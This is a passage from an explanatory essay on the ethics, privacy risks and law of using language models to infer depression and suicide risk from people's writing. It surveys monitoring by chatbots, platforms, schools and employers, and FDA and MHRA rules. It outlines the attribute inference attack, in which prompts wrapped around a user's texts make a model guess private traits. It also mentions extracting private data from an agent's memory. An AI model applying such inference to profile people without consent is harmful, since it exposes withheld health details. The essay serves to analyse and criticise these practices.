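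This approach favours existing habits, which is a weakness because a new practice might save lives. Nissenbaum allows for this by treating a break with existing norms as wrong unless the new practice serves important values better. Anyone who wants to score people's messages therefore has to show a benefit, not just that the text was easy to obtain.

### Finding people who don't want to say

Suicide prevention is the strongest candidate for a benefit of inferring mental states. In the first version of their University College London study, Onysk and Huys suggest that their method could help identify people at higher risk of suicide who are "reluctant to disclose suicidality". They also warn that others could use similar methods to infer mental states that people "wish not to disclose".

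Both descriptions are of the same capability, in which a model reads what someone wrote about other things and estimates something they have withheld. The text, model and output can be identical in both cases. The two cases differ in who receives the estimate and how they use it, and the model controls neither. A developer also cannot build a version that works only on people who are silent out of shame and fails on people who are silent because they fear losing their job or their children, and often the same people have both reasons.

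Onysk and Huys also fear that someone could use a readout of a person's mood together with methods of changing it for profit, for example on people who are depressed or addicted to gambling. They propose regulation as a remedy.

Doctors may sometimes break confidentiality to prevent a death, which is one argument for overriding a person's silence. However, doctors who do so normally have a statement or an act as evidence. The UCL model offers only a rough prediction, which the researchers could check against what participants reported but not against what they concealed. A prediction this uncertain couldn't justify telling someone's family, though it could justify asking the person how they are, which leaves them free not to answer.

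NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. No one needed to infer those thoughts, because she had told the chatbot outright. Her case is a strong reason for companies to decide how a chatbot should respond when someone says they are suicidal, but a much weaker reason to score everyone who hasn't said so.

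### How much ordinary text gives away

Language models can estimate many things about a writer besides depression. A complaint about a tram strike, a mortgage and a daughter's first exam suggests the writer's type of city, income and age without stating any of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Staab and colleagues with the first study of how well language models make such guesses. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) lists age, location and occupation among the things models could infer from indirect clues.

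Security researchers call this an attribute inference attack. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it formally. The attacker puts instructions before and after a user's texts, gives the result to a model, and gets back a guess for each attribute on a list:

instructions + the user's texts + instructions → guessed attributes

The attacker then looks for the model and the wording that produce the most correct guesses. Lin did essentially the same thing with interview transcripts, using the items of the PHQ-8 in place of age, location and gender. Security researchers call this procedure an attack and clinical researchers call it an assessment, but nothing in the formula or the model distinguishes the two.

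Removing names gives limited protection. The survey reports that Staab and colleagues found only a small improvement in privacy from anonymising text on the user's side or relying on models trained to behave well. One reason, according to *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), is that a model can combine weak signals spread across a text. In the paper's test, a model acting as a profiler uses meaning, context and style to guess the writer's attributes before and after anonymisation, and gives each guess a confidence rating.

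A mental-health service could compare its depression scores for the same text before and after anonymisation. The scores would probably change very little, because they aren't based on the names and places that anonymisation removes. Anonymisation can at best hide whose score it is, and it may not do even that if a model can work out the writer's age, city and job from the remaining text.

Diaries and chats that reveal little to today's models may also reveal more to future ones. The survey describes work on images in which more capable models were better at inferring personal attributes, and the same may hold for text.

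### Teenagers' phones

Phones provide far more text than a diary. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that language models could analyse teenagers' smartphone data and predict depressed moods within days. Isaac Treves's team is developing an app that would respond to such a prediction by nudging the teenager towards more positive thoughts. The app is meant to help, but Onysk and Huys fear that the same combination of inferring a mood and changing it could be misused.

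One argument for collecting data this way is that doctors could see how a treatment is going in time to change it. BBRF's *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents* describes a pilot study of depressed teenagers with anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. The researchers combined movement data collected passively by the teenagers' phones with ChatGPT's analysis of text. The results gave doctors a way to monitor and adjust therapy in progress.

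For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected more than six million entries that 465 teenagers at elevated risk of suicide had typed on their own phones, in all kinds of apps. About one in eight of the entries flagged as suicide-related came from apps that probably don't involve talking to anyone, such as a browser or a notes app, where people type things they have chosen to tell nobody.

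The researchers compared a list of suicide-related words and phrases with GPT-4o mini, now an old model. Each found 86% of the suicide-related entries in a labelled sample. But only 57% of the entries the word list flagged were about suicide, and only 36% of those the model flagged.

Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of teenagers and judged 4,399 to be about suicide. The researchers estimated that only 14.5% of these sincerely expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so about one flagged entry in 13 was the kind a monitoring system would be meant to detect. Another 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" ("kill myself").

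To check those flags, adults read thousands of private messages and searches, most of which turned out to be harmless. Any service that has people review its alerts, as a careful one should, causes the same loss of privacy. Better models could reduce it, and Bloom and colleagues say they should test models trained specifically on teenagers' language.

The teenagers also wrote about other people. In some entries, they comforted a suicidal friend or asked for help for a friend. The software recorded only what participants typed, not the replies, but a message such as "please don't" followed by a friend's name still reveals something about the friend. That friend never joined the study, and the phone owner's consent cannot cover information about them.

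### Scores for people who had skipped the questionnaire

The Ash study raises a different question about consent because its data already existed. Tieleman and colleagues had 3,111 users with questionnaire scores and wanted more training examples. They drew 3,000 users at random, removed those with fewer than ten messages, and had Claude estimate a PHQ-9 total for the rest. They kept the 521 users whom Claude scored below 10 and left out those it scored at 10 or above. The team then used its own model to score another 1,892 users, and scored them again after the model improved. In all, the team added 2,413 users to the training data with estimated PHQ-9 totals in place of questionnaire scores.

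Some people who skipped the questionnaire may have found it dull, while others may not have wanted their depression measured. The model treats both groups alike, which it can do because 3,111 other people answered. As more people answer, leaving the questionnaire blank protects a person's privacy less.

Tieleman and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method gives an estimate whenever someone uses the app, "not only when they choose to complete a questionnaire". This helps users who want to be monitored but keep forgetting the questionnaire, but it also means that users who leave it blank on purpose can no longer choose not to be assessed.

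An independent ethics board decided that the study was exempt under category 4(ii) of the US rules on research with people. Under this category, researchers don't need consent to use information that exists for some other reason, as long as they record it so that they can't readily identify anyone and don't contact the people it describes or try to identify them.

The exemption is easier to defend than it may sound. Nobody's care depended on the estimates, and the researchers did not need to know whose they were. The model is meant for people who ignore questionnaires, and they would probably ignore a consent request too, so asking for consent could have undermined the study. A message saying that a company wanted to estimate their depression might also upset some of them.

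The main weakness is the condition about identity, because a user's data could include up to 300 messages with a mental-health chatbot. Such messages can identify someone even without a name, especially now that language models can guess a person's age, location and occupation. Slingshot AI itself withholds the conversations for privacy reasons.

In the teenagers' pronoun study, by contrast, researchers obtained the agreement of both the teenager and a parent before collecting any text. Teenagers need more protection than adults, which explains part of the difference. But the exemption depends on whether the information already exists and whether the researchers can identify anyone, regardless of how intimate the conclusion is.

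The exemption also applies only to the research. A live feature that tracks users' scores and recommends more care when those scores rise has to link each score to a user, so it couldn't meet the same conditions. If Slingshot AI launches such a feature, it can't cite the ethics board's decision as approval.

### What agreeing to chat covers

People who write to Ash agree to let software process their words so it can reply. They presumably also want it to notice if they sound desperate, because a good reply depends on that. An assessment that shapes the next message and is then discarded is arguably part of the conversation they asked for.

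When the company keeps a user's total on the 0–27 scale and compares it from week to week, it raises a separate question of consent. Tieleman and colleagues suggest several uses for the score, including changing the chatbot's approach when someone isn't improving, alerting a human reviewer, and identifying groups with high rates of depression. A user could reasonably welcome the first, want to discuss the second and refuse the third. A single checkbox for the terms of service doesn't let users make these choices separately, even if the terms mention all three uses.

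It is hard to judge from people's behaviour how many would agree to have their mental states inferred. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 young adults surveyed in the United States had used chatbots for mental-health support, and that this use was linked to more symptoms of anxiety and depression. This shows that many people will tell a chatbot how they feel, but not whether they would accept having their symptoms scored. Monitoring studies can't show this for everyone either, because people who object to monitoring don't volunteer.

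Bloom and colleagues note that young people are often acutely aware of monitoring and change their language to avoid it, for example by writing "sewerslide" for suicide. They warn that teenagers who know someone is watching may disclose less or move to platforms with less monitoring.

A company that wants to know what its users accept should describe a concrete case to them, including who would see the score, what would happen next and how often the score would be wrong. If Nissenbaum is right, a user could approve of a score that only they can see and reject the same score if it were sent to a manager, so the company would learn very little from a general question about "using AI to detect depression".

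### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent | Scoring people who don't know about it | Wrong scores, and pressure to agree |
| Processing on the device | The company reading the text | Other people with access to the phone |
| Not storing the score | Leaks and copies of old scores | New scores from any text the company keeps |
| Deleting the text | Scoring by later, better models | Models already trained on it, and decisions already made |
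| Limits on reuse | Scores reaching employers, insurers or advertisers | Misuse by those who may see them |

Separate consent means asking users specifically whether they agree to be scored, and letting them chat even if they refuse. This is harder with teenagers, because a parent who agrees to monitoring may expect to see the results, and the teenager may be hiding their symptoms from that parent.

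Processing on the device works best with simple methods. Bloom and colleagues point out that word lists protect privacy better than language models, and a word list can easily run on a phone. The model behind the Ash scores has 27 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have free. For now, users may have to choose between a crude score that stays on their phone and a better one that requires sending their conversations to a company.

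Not storing the score does little to protect users if the company keeps their conversations, since it can produce the score again in seconds. Other records can also reveal private information. The 2025 survey describes evidence that the written reasoning of language models can disclose more private information than their answers, and *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes researchers who extracted private information from an AI agent's memory just by asking it questions. A chatbot that notes "user seems moderately depressed" for the next conversation has stored a score.

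This safeguard also conflicts with other good practices. A clinic needs to keep estimates, with their sources and model versions, so that patients can dispute them and staff can count the errors. Forecasts may need a history too. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other methods for forecasting mental health from phone sensors, and found that adapting a model to the individual made forecasts of severe states much better. It would be sensible for clinics to store scores that their patients can see, and for general-purpose chatbots not to produce scores at all.

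If one of the 2,413 Ash users asked the company to delete their messages today, it could, but the model would already have learned from them. Reliably removing that influence would require retraining the model without their data. A company should therefore ask for consent before training, when it can honor a refusal by leaving that person's data out.

Limits on reuse address a harm that the other safeguards mostly miss, in which a score produced with consent and for a good reason later reaches someone who was never part of the agreement. These limits depend on the company keeping its word after a change of owner or a bad financial year. The company could make its promise harder to break by encrypting each score with a key that only the user holds.

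## Monitoring by platforms, schools, employers and others

Companies and charities were searching people's posts for signs of suicide risk years before ChatGPT existed. Early systems used lists of phrases or simple classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories). Chatbot companies now have better tools and far more intimate text, but they still have to decide whom to tell when they detect a risk and whether the writer gets a say.

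### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

In October 2014, Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. It searched for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to" in the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

The app did not notify the people whose tweets it searched. A worried friend could subscribe, but so could a bully or a violent former partner, who would then get an email whenever the other person was at their lowest. Samaritans at first defended the app by pointing out that the tweets were public. After protests, many of them from people with mental-health problems, it suspended the app within ten days and never brought it back. Radar didn't run long enough to show whether its alerts helped anyone.

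Facebook began testing its own system in the United States in 2017 and extended it that year to most other countries, but not to the European Union. Its classifiers examined posts and live videos, along with comments such as "Are you OK?" from friends. Staff reviewed what was flagged and could show the person a list of places to get help or, if the danger seemed immediate, call local emergency services. Users couldn't opt out.

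In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year. Some of those people may well be alive because of that help. But the figure counts only responses, not how many people were in danger, how many had friends who would have called for help anyway, or what the visit was like for those who were fine.

### What OpenAI detects

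People tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or mania, a state of extreme energy and often poor judgement. The two groups overlap somewhat.

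By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming more than a billion weekly users, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the percentages have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are based on what people write, not on interviews with them. OpenAI warns that the figures may change a lot as its methods improve.

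Language models do part of this monitoring. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers and reasoning models among the tools the company uses to search for potential harm, alongside older methods such as blocklists. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also carried warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence that ChatGPT can use later when a serious concern comes up. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses rose by 39% with the update when signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations. This helps someone who mentions a suicide plan on Monday and asks an innocent-sounding question about medicines on Thursday.

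The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. Even so, a wrong note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a novelist or a nurse, who couldn't see why. It would be fairer to let users read and correct the notes about them.

### Small error rates and a billion users

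In an October 2025 post, OpenAI accepts that a system must tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of dangerous conversations, but it gives no error rates. The table shows what different false-alarm rates would mean for a billion weekly users, 1.5 million of whom show signs of suicidal planning. At the assumed detection rate of 90%, the system would miss 150,000 of them every week.

| Share of other users flagged by mistake | False alarms a week | Flags that are right |
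|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,985,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 998,500 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 99,850 | 93% |

The Ash model's rate was 36%, though its task, estimating a total depression score, was much harder. Even a system that wrongly flags only one user in 10,000 raises almost 100,000 false alarms a week.

Errors also add up. If a system wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of users each week, about one user in 20 would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who write crime fiction or look after a suicidal relative.

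The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the 0.15% figure. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted 0.1% of users and the company didn't correct for this, around two thirds of the users included in the estimate would be false positives.

Human review can remove many false alarms, but not at this scale. If the system were as accurate as the one in the bottom row and a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 3,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so it must be sending them only a small fraction of the conversations counted in its estimates.

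Reviewers make mistakes too. Platformer notes that the clinicians who advised OpenAI disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable. They were judging the replies rather than the user's risk, but it is hardly easier to judge from a chat whether a stranger's life is in immediate danger.

### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the protections that the company promised a week later. Parents can now link their account to their teenager's. If automated systems detect signs of self-harm and a reviewer agrees that the teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless they have opted out. The parents can't read the conversation. OpenAI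 expects some false alarms and considers them better than not alerting parents.

In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a package that the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested using accounts on which adults posed as teenagers. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, reports for the institute that the testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of such conversations.

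OpenAI objects that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, the company thinks most of the tests may have ended before the alerts started working. Fowler replies that some failures came well after those first hours. Both could be right about different accounts, and OpenAI could resolve the disagreement by letting outsiders repeat the test on accounts it confirms are active.

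A system that sends an alert only after weeks of worrying messages will raise fewer false alarms, but it will miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night of an attempt. Parents who know about the alerts may also take the absence of one as a sign that their child is fine. On prompts where clinicians thought a crisis resource was needed, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the new teen mode and 23% afterwards, although after the change it more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The institute gets some of its money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it rates, and says it has full editorial independence.

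Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. With Trusted Contact, a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests how to start a conversation with them. Staff then review the case, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for this review. A contact who is notified learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but gets no transcript.

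The main weakness of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is that few people may know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer signed up as a new user and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. It also hasn't shown whether calls from trusted contacts made users safer.

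Other systems alert only the user. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with crisis services when it finds them. A false alarm then only irritates the user for a few seconds.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI has treated danger to oneself and danger to others differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it may report an imminent threat of serious harm to other people, but was not referring self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Its April 2026 post on community safety again mentions telling the police only about danger to others.

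Teenagers may be an exception. When OpenAI introduced parental alerts, it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September, or about 15 a week. The company's post gives no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), so readers can't tell whether any of the referrals concerned self-harm. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, according to Rijo (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (*ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). To be useful, it would have to include how many people the police visited, how many of them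 were in danger, and how many came to harm because of the visit.

Even a correct referral may not reach the right police force. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raises the question of whether the company would alert the police where the user lives or where OpenAI has its headquarters. It can alert the user's local police only if it knows where the user is.

### Schools

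American schools have monitored students' writing for longer than chatbot companies have monitored their users', and journalists have obtained records of the results. Gaggle searches the documents and emails in students' school accounts. GoGuardian's Beacon looks for signs of suicide risk in students' browser searches and typing. Both run at night and at weekends. The alerts described here came from keyword lists and machine-learning classifiers, and the companies publish too little to show how far language models have replaced them.

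A counsellor or head teacher usually gets the alert. If it arrives outside school hours and nobody at the school answers, the police may visit the student's home. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 44% of teachers said that the police had contacted at least one student at their school because of something monitoring software had flagged. That figure covers threats and other behaviour as well as self-harm.

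The Associated Press obtained records of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be no problem, and more than 200 came from homework. The remaining 400 or so deserved attention, a better ratio than many suicide prediction models achieve, although the alerts also covered dangers other than suicide.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these children may have needed urgent protection, while others may have been frightened into never typing such a thing again, and the count doesn't show how many were in each group.

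Two cases from one school district show why people disagree strongly about this software. In December 2024, The New York Times reported on Neosho, Missouri, where a girl had written to a friend that she planned to overdose. The school's software raised an alert, and the police woke her mother. The girl had already taken the pills, but she survived. In the same district, officers visited a 17-year-old at night because of a poem she had written years earlier. Her family described the visit as one of the worst experiences of her life.

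A rescue like the first one is strong evidence that an alert can save a life, but it can't show how many alerts do so, or whether students in monitored schools die by suicide less often. Gaggle's claim to have saved thousands of lives is its own estimate, made without a comparison group. In 2023, the research organisation RAND looked for evidence of benefits and harms and found very little of either, though school staff told its researchers that alerts had led them to students they would otherwise have missed.

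Monitoring also creates sensitive records that can be exposed by accident. When The Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about Gaggle from a school district in Vancouver, Washington, the district mistakenly gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Students had written about depression, suicide and eating disorders, and anyone with the links could read the files without a password.

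A school considering such software should first check whether a counsellor has time to see the students it flags. If the next available appointment is six weeks away, the money would probably do more good as part of a counsellor's salary. A school that buys the software anyway could avoid many police visits by limiting monitoring to hours when its own staff can respond.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

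Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers text with people in distress. In 2018 it set up a company, Loris, which sold software that helps customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity gave Loris anonymised conversations from its crisis service to help develop the software, and stood to receive part of the revenue.

Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and within days the charity ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. Crisis Text Line had argued that nobody could identify the texters and that the money would support a free service. Both points were reasonable, and no leak of anyone's identity is known. The texters had also agreed to the charity's terms. But someone who is thinking of suicide is in no state to study a long legal document, and would be unlikely to guess that their messages might help a company calm angry customers.

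The case did not involve inferred scores, but it shows that an organisation with good intentions can put crisis conversations to commercial use, and that removing names did not make this acceptable to the public. A mental-health chatbot provider that runs short of money will have the same kind of data and the same incentive to use it commercially.

### Employers, insurers, advertisers and states

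Onysk and Huys fear that an employer could dismiss staff whose messages point to future sick leave. An employer already has its staff's messages and records of their past absences, so it could train a model, without using a questionnaire, to find employees who write like those who later went on leave.

The model wouldn't have to be very accurate, either. If the people it flags take more leave on average than their replacements would, the employer saves money by dismissing them, even if most of them would have stayed well. The employer can also hide the score by calling the dismissals an ordinary reorganisation, which leaves those dismissed unable to contest it.

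The dismissals are hypothetical, but employers already analyse staff messages. CNBC reported in 2024 that several large American companies used software from Aware, which can measure employees' mood from their messages on services such as Slack. According to Aware, the mood measurements cover groups and don't name individuals, although a separate tool can identify people during an investigation. Measuring a department's mood could help a manager notice that a new shift pattern is making everyone miserable, but in a team of four, a group measurement comes close to measuring individuals.

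In the best-known insurance case, which involved no model, Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian on long-term leave for depression, lost her disability payments in 2009. She said that the insurer, Manulife, had cited Facebook photos in which she looked happy on a beach and at a bar. Manulife replied that it would not end payments because of such material alone. A smile in a holiday photo is very weak evidence about depression, and a model's score could rest on equally weak evidence yet look like a measurement.

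Advertisers have come closer to using inferred moods. In 2017, The Australian published details of a document in which Facebook told advertisers it could recognise when teenagers felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook said it didn't offer tools to target people by their emotional state, and there is no proof that the capability was used. There is better evidence that companies have shared health data for advertising. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the online-therapy company BetterHelp of sharing customers' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook and others for advertising, after promising to keep them private.

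Governments can obtain people's conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that between January and June 2026, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. The figures don't show the reasons for the requests, and they are not evidence that any government scores people's mental health from chats. But a government that has someone's conversations can run them through a model without the chatbot company's help. In 2018, Canada's public health agency arranged a more benign pilot to look for regional rises in suicide risk on social media, without following up individuals.

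### Rescue without consent

The case for intervening starts with users who tell a company's chatbot that they intend to die. A 29-year-old woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her family and therapist left almost 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot had recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. In NPR's report, Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people who intend to die need to connect with a trained person, which chatbots don't let them do.

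Stopping a suicide attempt can be consistent with respecting the person's wishes. Suicidal crises often pass, and roughly nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A passer-by who pulls a stranger back from a bridge railing without asking for consent overrides what that person wants at the time, but may protect what they will want for decades afterward.

However, a company has only text to go on, unlike the passer-by, who can see the railing. The person could be writing a song, quoting a friend or describing a feeling they have lived with for years. A company that sent the police to everyone flagged by a system with a 0.1% error rate would send them to about a million people by mistake every week.

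Police wellbeing checks can be dangerous. In June 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick, Canada, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, while checking on her wellbeing. No software had flagged her, but a company's alert can also lead to a visit from armed police. In the United States, police kill Black people at more than twice the per-capita rate of White people. The model that Rai and colleagues trained on Facebook posts also worked much worse for Black users. A system that sends police could therefore miss more of the Black users who need help and put those it flags in more danger.

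Fear of such a visit may keep people from writing honestly. Futurism describes users' anger on learning that OpenAI might report conversations to the police, and quotes a public defender worried about the consequences for lawyers who write about crimes. According to the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for chatbot conversations to have the kind of privacy people get from a therapist. Therapists who break confidentiality to save a life have normally warned the client at the start that they might, and they know the client well enough to judge whether "I can't go on" means the client is in immediate danger.

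If even a modest share of the 1.5 million stopped confiding in chatbots for this reason, the loss could outweigh the rescues, since a chatbot can't encourage someone to seek help for a problem they no longer mention. The loss also depends on how good the chatbot's replies are, and is greater if they keep steering people towards a doctor than if they help people hide the problem.

Lawsuits push companies towards reporting more users. Techdirt (2025) argues that holding companies liable for users' deaths predictably produces surveillance, because monitoring everyone and calling the police is an easy way to look responsible. This argument has some merit, but liability could also lead companies to make their chatbots safer. Many of the lawsuits accuse chatbots of encouraging suicide, and a company can fix that by changing what the chatbot says, without telling anyone about the user.

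Asking for consent in advance avoids much of the conflict. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs peer groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members had asked in focus groups for this kind of option so that they could choose someone while they were thinking clearly. But it won't reach everybody, because people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, according to Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama. She says this is partly because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others.

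For those people, a company should first do everything it can without telling anyone, such as asking directly, staying in the conversation and offering to connect them to a crisis line with one tap. Contacting emergency services against their wishes is defensible when they have stated a plan they are about to carry out or have already begun, a trained person has read the conversation, and a health team can respond, but not on the basis of an inferred score alone, however high.

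### Support and surveillance

Suppose a person types "I can't do this any more" and a system flags the message. If the alert goes to a sister the person chose, and she phones, most people would call that support. It becomes surveillance if the alert goes to the person's manager, even though the message, the model and its accuracy are the same. The table shows who learns about a person's distress in each of the main programmes, and whether the person being monitored can refuse.

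| Programme | Method | Who may learn of it | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | List of phrases | Any follower who subscribes | Not at launch |
| Facebook | Classifiers, then staff | Emergency services | Only by leaving Facebook |
| Trusted Contact | Automated systems including language models, then staff | One adult the user chose | Yes, alerts are off by default |
| ChatGPT teen alerts | Automated systems including language models, then staff | A linked parent | The parent can turn alerts off |
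| School software | Keywords and classifiers, sometimes staff | School staff, sometimes police | Rarely, because schoolwork requires the account |
| Crisis Text Line and Loris | Reuse of anonymised conversations | A software company | Only by not asking for help |

People have a real choice about monitoring only if refusing it is not a great burden. An employee can in theory decline monitoring by finding another job, and a student can avoid the school's software by not doing homework on the school's laptop. Trusted Contact users can easily refuse the alert, since they lose nothing by ignoring the feature. It is less clear that they can easily refuse the detection, because OpenAI's systems look for danger in conversations whether or not the user has named a contact.

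It also matters who gains from the monitoring. A parent who learns that a child is suicidal usually wants what the child will later want, so alerting the parent can be justified even when a 13-year-old objects. The exception is when the child is afraid of the parent, and a reviewer who can't see the family may not know this. An insurer gains by paying less, so its interest in the score conflicts with the patient's. Schools have mixed interests because they want students to be safe but also want to be able to show that they did something.

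Optional, private monitoring can become coercive without any change to the software. A university might offer students an optional weekly mood score that only they can see, and later ask to see the scores of students who apply for an extension. Students who refuse would find it harder to get the extension. Anyone who approves such a programme should write down in advance who may receive the scores, and require new consent from every participant before adding a recipient.

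## What the law permits

No single law governs inferred symptom scores in the EU, the UK or the United States. Anyone proposing to use such a score has to check whether the tool is a medical device, whether the score is protected health data, and whether a law forbids that particular use. The answers depend on who runs the tool and what they claim it does. As of December 2026, software that estimates a person's PHQ-9 total from their written messages can be legal in some offices but not in others.

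### Is the tool a medical device?

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent largely from the product's design and marketing. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices to include some products that increase patients' access to professionals, so a tool that only refers people to a clinician isn't necessarily exempt.

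The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI. According to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Members were most worried about products that diagnose people without a clinician. A diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidality, and they agreed that current AI systems could not do this reliably. They wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomised trials before such a product went on open sale. Their advice doesn't bind the FDA, but a developer should expect similar questions.

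Software can avoid device regulation in two main ways. One is an exclusion that Congress created in 2016 for software that supports health professionals' decisions. It applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A tool that links each item score to a sentence in the patient's messages has a reasonable case for exclusion, but one that outputs only a total does not. Consumer apps can't use this exclusion because their users aren't health professionals.

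The other way is to sell a low-risk wellness product. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to make claims about general wellness, not specific conditions. An app that helps people reflect on their week could qualify, but one that tells them they have moderately severe depression almost certainly could not. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that time-critical uses and unvalidated data can also bring low-risk software under FDA oversight. An alert about a possible suicide attempt tonight is a time-critical use.

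The FDA revised its guidance on both routes on 6 January 2026, without the usual public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency's commissioner presented the changes as cutting unnecessary regulation of AI, although neither guidance document specifically mentions AI. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that such guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no enforceable duties, so a company that builds its business on the guidance is relying on the FDA not to change its position.

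Slingshot AI has chosen to offer Ash as a wellness product. Thomas Hull, a psychologist who spoke about the company's work at the November meeting, argued that such products can remain low-risk under existing rules, and said that users repeatedly see notices that Ash can't diagnose. The wellness classification is easier to defend for a chatbot that only talks with users than for one that estimates PHQ-9 totals and alerts a human reviewer, which is one of the uses Tieleman and colleagues suggest.

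*Digital Mental Health Technology*, from the British regulator MHRA, sets out unusually specific rules for this kind of software. A product is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does something complex with data. Scoring, screening and indicating severity count as clinical tasks. A wellness label doesn't exempt a product if its marketing suggests a medical purpose, or if the app includes the PHQ-9 and lets people continue whatever their score.

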